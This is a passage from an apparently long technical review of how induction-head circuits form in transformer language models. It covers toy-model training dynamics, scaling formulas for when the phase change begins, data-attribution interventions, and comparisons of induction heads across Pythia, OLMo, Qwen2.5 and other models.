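When Muşat and colleagues trained the model, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item match that information, and one outputs the label found. Together they form an induction head. Training only these three and keeping the other 16 at zero gave almost the same curves, but the induction head formed slightly sooner.

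In the toy calculation, strengths of exactly zero would never grow. This model can start learning because attention with zero weights still averages over the context. That average contains the correct label, so copying it to the output works better than predicting nothing, and the copying part grows first. The matching part can grow next because, even before the first layer has learned anything, each label carries a faint trace of the item before it. The trace is stronger there than in later labels, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an earlier label divides its attention among fewer tokens. The previous-token part comes last and grows quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use its output. The parts therefore form in the reverse of the order in which they run, as in Reddy's reduced model.

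Averaging also explains the effect of context length. With more pairs, the correct label is a smaller share of the average, so the copying part takes a time proportional to $N$. The matching part depends on two diluted signals and takes a time proportional to $N^2$. Overall,

$$T_{\text{induction}} = \Theta(N^2) ,$$

which means that for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long. Experiments with the reduced model agree. The proof of this result assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all the input vectors are perpendicular to each other, and that the question is always about the last item.

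*How Transformers Get Rich* also finds a plateau that grows with context length, but a different rule. It studies a task with two targets. The easier one is to copy the token two places before the current one, and the harder one needs an induction head. The model learns most of the easy target at once, makes almost no progress on the other for a long time, and then learns it suddenly. For a sequence of length $\ell$, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

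$$\frac{(1 + r)^2\,\ell\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2} ,$$

where $r$ is the weight of the easy target relative to the harder one, $\sigma$ is the initial size of the weights and $w$ is how sharply the target picks out matching tokens. Here doubling the context only doubles the wait. The difference is probably due to the training method, since the researchers finished training the first layer before they started on the second. Attention to the previous token was therefore perfect from the start, and one source of dilution was gone. The logarithm also fits the toy calculation, where smaller initial strengths cost much less time when only two parts have to grow. In this model, those two parts are the query and key weights.

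### When more than one circuit could form

A model can sometimes predict the next token without an induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer science texts, where "Turing" usually follows "Alan", so a model can memorise the pair. In a text about the mathematician Alan Baker, the memorised pair is wrong and the model has to use the context.

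Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a mixture of both situations. The memorised pairs formed first because they need only one part. After that, they already gave the right answer in most cases, and those cases no longer contributed to the gradient for the induction head. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the tokens in question are so rare that the model can't memorise them, and a fraction $v$ of the others have an unusual successor in the current text. The gradient for the induction head then shrinks to about

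$$r + (1 - r)\,v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If $r$ is 10% and $v$ is 20%, the induction head gets 28% of the gradient and forms later. If both are zero, it gets almost none. Repetition within a text strengthens the gradient instead. This agrees with what language models do before the phase change, when they rely on common word pairs and crude copying.

Several possible induction heads can also compete. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head could be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the same task in the same way. Musat and colleagues varied two of the model's initial weights and recorded which circuit formed. The initial weights determined the outcome, often with a sharp boundary, so a tiny difference at the start could lead to a different circuit.

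Whether a circuit forms can depend on how strongly the other circuits start, as well as on its own start. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to form when its own matching weight starts large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a large matching weight in the 1–2 circuit, and the 1–2 circuit needs large matching weights in both itself and the 2–3 circuit. The researchers explain this by the parts that the circuits share. Both circuits that start in layer 1 use the same previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The 2–3 circuit needs layers 2 and 3 for different jobs, so it interferes with both. If it starts strong, it can hold back the 1–3 circuit, which leaves room for the 1–2 circuit. This explanation is plausible for a model with three heads, and the training curves from 12 random starts seem to support it. Working out such interactions in a model with hundreds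 of heads would be far harder.

This means interpretability researchers can find the same algorithm in two models with the same design and training data, but in different heads. Someone who retrains a model from new random weights can expect induction heads to form again, but not necessarily in the same layers.

Larger models may also form several of these circuits at once. Singh and colleagues' main model had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them developed some induction behaviour. The strongest head solved 98% of the examples on its own, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1% because the other seven compensated. Ablating one head at a time can therefore make an important head look dispensable. When the researchers trained the model with only one second-layer head, any of the eight could learn the task, but more slowly. Extra heads speed up learning even when the finished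 model doesn't need them. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model.

However, the heads are not independent. The second head to emerge in the full model was among the slowest when it learned alone, so the first head may have helped it form. Three previous-token heads in the first layer also fed the induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* describes a similar process in another small setting, where heads first compete for the same attention pattern and then specialise one after another.

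### What the toy settings leave out

A language model learns thousands of things at once, but in most of these tasks little besides induction lowers the loss. If many circuits each produced a plateau and then a drop in loss at different times, the average loss could still fall smoothly. We can't tell from these small models how many other circuits form suddenly without a visible drop in the average loss.

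The simplifications also affect the timing. Real models have MLPs, many layers and many heads, and they train on small random batches from small random weights. Reddy points out that some language models, unlike the toy models, use the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce them at the end, which may train much of the copying part in advance and make the slow stage unnecessary. The rules for how the wait grows with context length therefore don't predict how many tokens any real model must train on before the circuit forms. *How Transformers Get Rich* includes experiments on natural language, but its proof covers only the artificial task.

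The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues is the best link to language models. It resembles clamping because it supplied one part of the circuit in advance. The gain came earlier in two-layer models, as we would expect if the parts delay each other's formation. But the experiment changed only one part, so it can't show that matching and copying interact in language models as they do in the task with handwritten characters.

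Having several parts also can't fully explain why a circuit forms suddenly. Every attention head needs suitable query, key, value and output weights before it is useful, yet some attention patterns appear gradually. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks induction circuits and attention sinks, in which heads put much of their attention on the start token, in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. In the two models trained on the same dataset, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. The sinks reached half their final strength only after 264 billion tokens in the first model and 419 billion in the second. They formed sharply in the first model, but gradually in the second and in the third, which was trained on different data. Whether a change is sudden therefore also depends on the data and the architecture, and none of the toy models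 predicts which combinations will produce a sudden change.

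## Could the phase change have been predicted?

The toy models can't predict when the phase change will happen in a real language model, but Aoyama and colleagues have found a formula that gives a rough estimate. Other researchers have found measurements inside a model that may change shortly before its induction heads start working. All of this work started from a known circuit, though, and predicting an unknown one is harder.

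### A formula for the timing

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on web text, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each weight update) and the context length $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They fitted three straight lines to each model's best prefix-matching score, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and defined the onset as the point where the first two lines meet. They also included six models from the public Pythia family, for a total of 35.

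Their best fit for the number of weight updates before onset is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}} .$$

Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of training tokens at onset is

$$N = U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38} .$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. For one of their small runs and for the settings that all the Pythia models share, the formula gives:

| | Small run | Pythia |
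|---|---|---|
| Batch size $B$ | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context length $C$ | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| $B^{0.63}$ | 5.7 | 78.8 |
| $C^{0.38}$ | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Tokens at onset | 46 million | 820 million |
| Updates at onset | 2,800 | 390 |

In three runs with the small settings and different random seeds, the actual onset came after about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens. For Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt's rough figure of step 1,000 is later than the formula predicts, but the formula estimates when the rise starts, not when the induction heads are fully formed.

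Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length makes them form after 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. This may partly explain why published figures for when the heads form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

Model size has no statistically significant effect on when the phase change begins. The best estimate is that a model with ten times as many parameters needs less than 1% fewer updates to reach it, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer to 33% more. If this holds in general, developers could estimate when the phase change will begin in a large model by training a small one with the same settings. The evidence is thinner above 350 million parameters, because it comes only from Pythia models, which all use the same batch size and context length. The largest has 6.9 billion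 parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but the formula's exponents were fitted to the same 35 models. Multiplying both the predicted and the observed updates by $BC$ may also inflate the correlation slightly. A fairer test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the other seven. Aoyama and colleagues did this five times, and the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates.

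The formula predicts too early an onset for the original phase change. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a context of 8,192 tokens and trained on about a million tokens per update, so $B$ was about 128. With these values, the formula gives an onset at roughly 375 million tokens, but they reported a window of 1 to 3 billion. The error could come from the context length, which was four times the longest in the fit, or from the learning rate, training text or tokenization, which the formula leaves out.

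Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the formula breaks down for long contexts. A longer context puts more tokens into each update and contains more repetition, and both should help induction heads form. But it also adds more wrong tokens that a head could attend to. The two benefits probably level off, and in some of their long-context runs the onset seemed to come later. The toy tasks isolate the difficulty of finding the right token, which may be why they predict longer waits as context grows, whereas in the natural-text experiments induction heads mostly formed after fewer updates.

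### How much repetition the data needs

Aoyama and colleagues use two numbers to measure how much word pairs repeat within a text. The frequency $P_A$ is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. The reliability $P_B$ is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

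To find out how much repetition is enough, they trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. They generated the text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, in sequences of 64 tokens. The boundary between models with and without induction heads is roughly

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378} ,$$

which is where their fitted curve predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of them must have the same successor as before. If half of all tokens are repeats, 20% is enough.

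Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens start a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the token that followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In the web text from the timing experiments, split into 1,024-token sequences, about 46% of tokens are repeats, and 14% of those are followed by the same token as before. The formula would require 21%, yet induction heads form anyway. This may be partly because the artificial text spreads repetition evenly, while real repetition is concentrated in certain documents and phrases. A model can learn to copy from a page full of repeated names even if copying helps much less on most pages. The formula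 is therefore better evidence for the relative importance of frequency and reliability than for any exact threshold.

Other properties of the text matter mainly near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one of nine kinds of synthetic text. In that text, a few words were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and words belonged to categories whose members were followed by similar words.

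Repetition seems to affect the strength of induction heads more than their timing. In web text with fewer repeated pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more gradually and ended lower, but the onset didn't move significantly. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair.

### Signs inside the model

A formula based on training settings says nothing about what is happening inside a particular model. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu looks for an early sign in the outputs of individual heads. Xu gives the model 2,000 sequences that call for induction, records a head's output vector at the position where it should copy, and measures how many directions those vectors use. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, then

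$$\text{PR} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} .$$

This number, which Xu calls the participation ratio, is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 10 if they are spread evenly over ten. A head that copies many different tokens needs many directions. Xu compares it with the head's induction selectivity, which is the attention it pays to the token it should copy, divided by the attention it would pay to an ordinary token. In the head of Pythia 1B that ends up with the highest selectivity, the two measures develop as follows:

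| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

The participation ratio jumps at 0.54 billion tokens, when the head still shows no sign of induction. The head's selectivity is first seen above Xu's threshold of 50 at 6.3 billion tokens, about twelve times as many, but it could have passed the threshold earlier because Xu used no snapshots between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens for this comparison. A separate test on the same model found that some head had already reached a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If this was the same head, the gap shrinks to about fourfold or less. The selectivity of 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens also fits the formula's estimate that the rise begins at about 820 million. The jump may therefore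 precede the start of induction by a few hundred million tokens at most.

Xu found the same order in all ten induction heads examined, across three models. Xu already knew that these heads would be induction heads at the end of training, so the result doesn't show how often the participation ratio rises without an induction head following. The ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks, and Xu says that it indicates specialised computation in general. Researchers could use it to identify heads worth examining, but not to predict what those heads are about to do.

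Another possible sign is unusual sensitivity to small disturbances, which physical systems often show near a phase transition. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar by making small random changes to a model's weights and measuring whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. If a model is balanced between a state that can do induction and one that can't, its losses on all the tokens that induction helps predict should move together.

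In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, this link between induction tokens began to change as early as step 128, well before the formula's onset at step 390. But the public snapshots were too far apart to show how the change unfolded, so Lee and colleagues trained a similar model and saved it every 100 steps. In that model, the induction score started to rise just before the link between tokens on repeated random sequences strengthened, which makes the link a good marker of the change but not an early warning.

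### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient doesn't require researchers to choose a behaviour to test. It measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss near its current value. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings close to the current one, $w^*$, whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss. The coefficient is then

$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)} .$$

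Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the volume by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is much flatter near zero, $\lambda$ is only 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ therefore means the model can change in many ways without getting worse. In this sense it is simpler than a model with the same number of weights and a higher $\lambda$.

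Nobody can calculate these volumes for a language model. Researchers instead move the weights randomly near their current values and measure how much the loss rises on average. They can also move the weights of just one head, or measure the loss on just one kind of text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced both variations and applied them to a two-layer model without MLPs.

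The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers grouped heads by how their coefficients changed during training, the groups matched the roles they had identified using other tests. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with low coefficients, while the heads that had memorised many common phrases ended with high ones. We would expect this if memorising takes more information than following a simple rule.

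The measure also led to a testable prediction. The model had two induction heads with almost equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, so Wang and colleagues inferred that it specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head in turn, the tokens whose predictions worsened most without this one did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

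That prediction is about what a head does, though, not when it will form. The grouping used curves from the entire training run, so it could sort the heads only after training had ended. The theory behind the estimate also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. Wang and colleagues think the estimates rank the heads correctly but can't guarantee that the values are accurate.

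### Speeding up and delaying the circuit

If researchers know which data produce induction heads, they should be able to change when the heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the researchers estimated the influence of each training example $z$ on one head as

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f .$$

Here $\theta$ contains only that head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the example $z$, $f$ measures how well the head does induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The influence is large when learning from $z$ would move the head's weights in a direction that affects how well it does induction.

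The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were extremely repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and strings of repeated gibberish. Since such examples appear steadily throughout training, monitoring the data would not have helped predict the phase change.

To test the estimates, the researchers retrained four Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Ignoring the most influential examples made induction heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing either to random examples had little effect. The token-loss difference changed along with the induction scores. The models eventually reached similar scores either way, so the influential examples mostly affected how quickly the heads formed.

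They also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% by the end of the training window. In the largest model, patterns from the 14-million-parameter model worked better than the largest model's own patterns (a gain of about 10% versus 3%). This suggests that small models can help identify the data that matter for larger ones, at least over this modest range of model sizes.

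Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, take a more general approach. They build a matrix $\chi$ that estimates how a measure of each head would respond if each training token counted slightly more. If $dh$ is a small change in how much the tokens count and $d\mu$ is the resulting change in the heads, then

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu ,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of the matrix. In principle, researchers can choose the change they want inside a model and calculate how to reweight the data to get it.

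One of the main patterns in $\chi$ links repeated word pairs to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet changed the weight of the tokens most closely tied to this pattern and trained four small models, each with 3 million parameters, at every setting:

| Weight of these tokens | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Form earlier and become stronger |
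| 4 | Form earlier and become stronger, often three |

These results seem to conflict with the finding that repetition affects strength but not onset. The conflict may come partly from different definitions of onset, because a steeper rise reaches any given score sooner even if it starts at the same time. Aoyama and colleagues also compared only seven levels of repetition in that test, so they could have missed a modest effect on onset.

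The timing of such an intervention can also matter. Lee and colleagues trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter model and made induction tokens count four times as much during a different 500-step period in each. Doing this in the first few hundred steps delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming properly. Doing it between steps 2,000 and 2,500 changed little, and doing it after step 4,000 sharply raised the induction score. The extra weight seems to help only once the model can use it. Wang and Murfet, by contrast, kept the extra weight on throughout training, so it was still in place when it became useful.

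### Could anyone have foreseen an unknown circuit?

A sceptic could object that researchers made all these forecasts after they knew about induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues date the onset with the prefix-matching score. Xu designed sequences that require induction, and Lee and colleagues sort tokens by whether they continue a repeated pair. Wang and Murfet calculate $\chi$ from a trained model that already has the circuit, using a pattern that earlier work had identified.

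This objection is weaker than it sounds for timing, because scientists often fit a formula to past cases and then test it on new ones. Induction heads form in nearly every language model, so there are many opportunities to run such tests. The best test would be to publish a prediction of when the phase change will occur before training a model with new settings. The present formula missed the original phase change, which suggests it would often fail this test, but that is a problem with the range of settings it covers, which more data could fix.

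The objection is much stronger for unknown circuits. Without a prefix-matching score, researchers have no curve to fit and can't tell when the change begins. A researcher in 2020 might still have predicted part of the change by studying the training text. Nearly a third of the tokens in the data of Şahin and colleagues continued an earlier word pair, and anyone could have counted these before training a model. The count would have shown that copying was worth learning, and an analysis of attention would have shown that one layer wasn't enough. Neither would have shown when the change would happen, because researchers can get the constant in the formula only by watching models train.

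Repeated word pairs are also unusually easy to think of and count. It is much less clear what to count to predict that a model will learn to plan or deceive. Two very different mechanisms can also fit the same training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet studied this with small models that judged whether sequences of parentheses were correct. A model could check that every parenthesis was properly matched or just compare the number of opening and closing ones, and both rules fit the training data.

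They used the local learning coefficient to choose extra training examples that should favour one rule over the other. Examples meant to favour counting worked as planned, and all 100 retrained models learned to count. Examples meant to favour matching also shifted the models in the right direction, but they did so by making the matching solution simpler, not by making the counting solution more complex as expected. The theory therefore got the outcome right but one explanation wrong, even though there were only two candidate mechanisms and both were known in advance.

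The closest example of finding an unknown mechanism comes from Wang and colleagues' two-layer model. They suspected that predicting longer phrases would require heads in both layers to work together, and that this might displace what some heads had learned about simpler phrases. To check, they compared each head's coefficient on ordinary text with its coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler phrases. This led them to a previously unidentified circuit for predicting common phrases, and other interpretability methods supported the finding. But the model had only 16 heads, they already had a hypothesis about what to look for, and they found the circuit after it had formed.

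## Does the same circuit appear in other models?

Two models can share a behaviour, such as continuing repeated text, without sharing the algorithm behind it. They can also share the algorithm but differ in wiring, meaning the kinds of components involved and the information passed between them. For example, GPT-2's position-based variant differs from the usual circuit mainly in its wiring.

### Training the same model again

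Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 127-million-parameter model with 12 layers of 12 heads and the same design as Meta's Llama models. They trained it on English web text, three times from each of several sets of initial layer weights. The three runs from each set differed in their embeddings, data order and tokenizer. The researchers counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3.

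The three runs from random weights produced 12 induction heads in total, and no two runs had one in the same position. If the four heads in each run were positioned at random among the 144 possible positions, there would be no overlap about 70% of the time, so chance alone could explain the result. Three runs can't rule out a mild preference for certain layers, but a list of head positions from one run was useless for finding the heads in another.

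The other starting points came from a short earlier round of training on different data. Between the two rounds, the researchers discarded the embeddings, the output matrix and the tokenizer, so only the layers carried over. The overlap in the table is the number of induction heads that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Earlier training | Induction heads in all three runs | Different positions used | Average overlap |
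|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Sequences of brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| English text | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

Training on English text or part-of-speech tags had already produced an induction circuit, and later training kept it in the same place. Training on bracket sequences had not, so the heads formed in new places each time. The part-of-speech model had seen no English words, only sequences such as "determiner, noun, verb", so the heads stayed in place because a working circuit already existed, regardless of the kind of text that had produced it.

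In Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, models with the same architecture and the same starting layer weights still formed attention heads in different positions. The models differed in their embeddings, data order and tokenizer, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the three caused the difference. Embeddings are also initial weights, so the result may not conflict with the three-layer model of Musat and colleagues, in which the initial weights decided which circuit formed.

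Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found similar variation in six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Most of the other runs relied on heads in the last three layers. The task differs slightly from induction because the codewords came from a fixed list, so a head could look for any word on it. That may be why a single layer was sometimes enough.

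The algorithm seems much more stable than the positions of the heads that carry it out. Singh and colleagues report that their main findings about how the previous-token, matching and copying steps interact hold across random seeds in their small transformer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) suggests a way to look for such stability in language models. It compares what heads attend to on the same text, so it can pair heads that do the same job in different places. It also warns against generalizing from a circuit found in only one trained copy of a model.

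### Building the circuit by hand

Fittschen and colleagues also analyzed the circuit in their English-trained model. It contains the usual previous-token heads and induction heads, but both depend on the first layer. Three heads in that layer copy the current token into the residual stream, and the first MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position.

That constant vector sounds useless, but the previous-token heads need it. Rotary attention turns pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If the query and key come from a vector that is the same everywhere, the content of the text drops out and the score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions:

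$$s(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p) .$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ turns per token, and the model learns the strengths $A_p$ and the offsets $\varphi_p$. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ makes a term largest at $\Delta = 1$, which is the previous token. The main previous-token head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the researchers removed the first MLP's output, but was 1.00 when they replaced that output with its average.

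The researchers then wrote the whole circuit into a random model by hand, without copying any trained weights. Before any training, the model's induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81. After training on 30 million words, its loss was about 0.23 nats lower than that of a model started from random weights. This matched the benefit of the full earlier round of English training. Later training also built the model's induction heads where the researchers had put them. This is unusually direct evidence that they understood the circuit, although they used measurements from the trained model and put the parts in the same heads as in that model.

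An account with only two heads therefore leaves out some of the connections in a model with MLPs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports another variation in a two-layer model, where the queries, keys and values for the matching step run mainly through the first MLP. An induction head can work without this routing, but the computation is otherwise the same.

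### How many induction heads does a model have?

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, made an early search for induction heads in public models, described in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open family of similar models, mostly from the middle layers onwards. In the largest GPT-2 model, head 20 of layer 21 attended to the correct earlier token for almost every token in a repeated *Harry Potter* paragraph. Head 0 of layer 12 did the same in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The search used the behavioural definition of an induction head, so it didn't show what mechanism produces this attention pattern.

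In May 2026, Xu counted induction heads in several larger or newer models. Each test sequence contains a random pair of tokens A B and ends with a second A. A head counts if its selectivity, its attention to B relative to an ordinary token, is at least 50:

| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model | 124 million | 144 | 3–6, depending on the threshold |
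| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 384 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | 128 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 256 | 3 |
| OLMoE | 1 billion active, 7 billion in total | 256 | 4 |

Five models are too few to establish Xu's conclusion that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The two Pythia models have almost the same share of induction heads, 2.9% and 2.3%, and the larger model has fewer induction heads partly because it has only a third as many heads in total.

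The counts also depend heavily on the threshold, because selectivity has no natural gap that separates induction heads from the rest. Pythia 1B shows how much difference this makes:

| Minimum selectivity | Heads that pass | Accuracy after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 4.05% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 11 | 0% |
| About 2 | 33 | – |

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* uses the lowest threshold. Xu measured how selective heads seem to be for a randomly chosen position and counted every head above the 99th percentile. This gives 33 heads in the finished model and as many as 43 in an earlier snapshot. Counts of three and 33 induction heads can therefore both be correct for the same model, because the smaller count covers the heads that account for most of the model's performance on this test, while the larger one includes heads with only a slight tendency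 towards induction.

A given selectivity threshold also has a different effect in each model. In OLMo 1B, removing only the two heads with selectivity above 100 cut accuracy from 1% to 0.05%. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads, and removing them cut accuracy from 4.8% to zero. All three models have induction heads, but induction is distributed differently across the heads in each.

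These accuracies are very low, and each test used only 2,000 sequences. OLMo 1B's correct answers fell from about 20 to one. Results from the controls also varied widely. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads from the same layers as the 11 in the table raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing each of eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%. Other heads evidently suppress the correct answer on these artificial sequences, so a change in accuracy doesn't measure the strength of the induction circuit alone. Xu's test on ordinary web text is reassuring because, at positions where copying could help, removing OLMoE's four induction heads hurt accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

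Part of the wiring recurs in these models too. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3% in OLMoE, as we would expect if the induction heads depend on them. The comparison is less careful than it looks, because the random controls apparently removed fewer heads. Their results are exactly the same as those of the controls for removing the three or four induction heads, which suggests that the same controls were used for both.

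Even a reliable count of induction heads would not distinguish between heads that do different jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, and finds evidence that some match a long stretch of preceding text while others match a short one. Two models with four induction heads each might therefore copy well in different situations.

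### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In an ordinary transformer layer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, to save memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have the grouped kind. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its performance on repeated random tokens:

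| Model | Score of the best head | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.67 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.77 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.91 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.97 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 6 |

The highest-scoring heads have fairly similar scores in Qwen2.5 and Pythia, except in the smallest Pythia model. The two families differ mainly in how many heads researchers must remove to stop the behaviour. Removing a few is enough in Qwen2.5, but many heads contribute in Pythia. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than model size, and that some large models may be easier to interpret than smaller ones.

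The experiment can't show that grouped-query attention, which is now common, causes the concentration, because Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The units being counted may differ as well. Venkatesh's explanation is that disabling one set of shared keys and values disrupts all the heads that use it, six or seven in these Qwen2.5 models. If the induction ablations worked this way, six of them could affect about 40 heads, and the apparent concentration would come partly from counting groups instead of heads.

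Xu found that removing three heads from Pythia 1B eliminated 94% of its accuracy, while Venkatesh needed 22 ablations in the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B. OLMo 1B, which has ordinary attention, depends on just two heads. One likely reason for the lower counts is that Xu measured accuracy and Venkatesh measured loss. When the correct token is only slightly more probable than the next candidate, a small disturbance can make the answer wrong while the token keeps much of its probability.

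The same difference could explain why the two disagree about the smallest Pythia model. Venkatesh finds no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, because its loss on the repeated token is 7.7 nats worse than uniform guessing. Xu reports that removing two heads cuts the model's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. A model can be right 4.7% of the time, hundreds of times more often than chance, and still have a very high average loss if it is confidently wrong on the other sequences. The induction heads seem to exist, but the rest of the model usually overrides their output on random tokens.

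OLMoE also differs from the others because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 MLPs in a layer. Every token still uses all the attention heads, so it isn't surprising that induction heads form. But the usual test misses a head in the circuit, head 15 of layer 3. This head attends to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after that copy, and its induction selectivity never rises above that of an ordinary head. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, removing it still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for removing random heads.

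Xu treats finding the earlier copy as a normal step in induction. The position-based variant in GPT-2 includes this step, but the standard circuit does not, because its previous-token head makes it unnecessary. OLMoE may therefore combine the standard circuit with something closer to the GPT-2 variant. The ablation shows only that the head matters, not what information it passes on.

### Models without ordinary attention

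A state-space model has no attention heads that can look back at every earlier token. It reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, the state. In the simplest version, the state $h_t$ and the output $y_t$ at token $x_t$ are

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t .$$

Anything the model needs later must be stored in the state $h_t$. Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, lets the update depend on the current token, so it can keep some information and discard the rest. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the model, reports an induction test in which a two-layer version trained on sequences of 256 tokens still succeeds on sequences of about a million. The test shows that the model can perform induction, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

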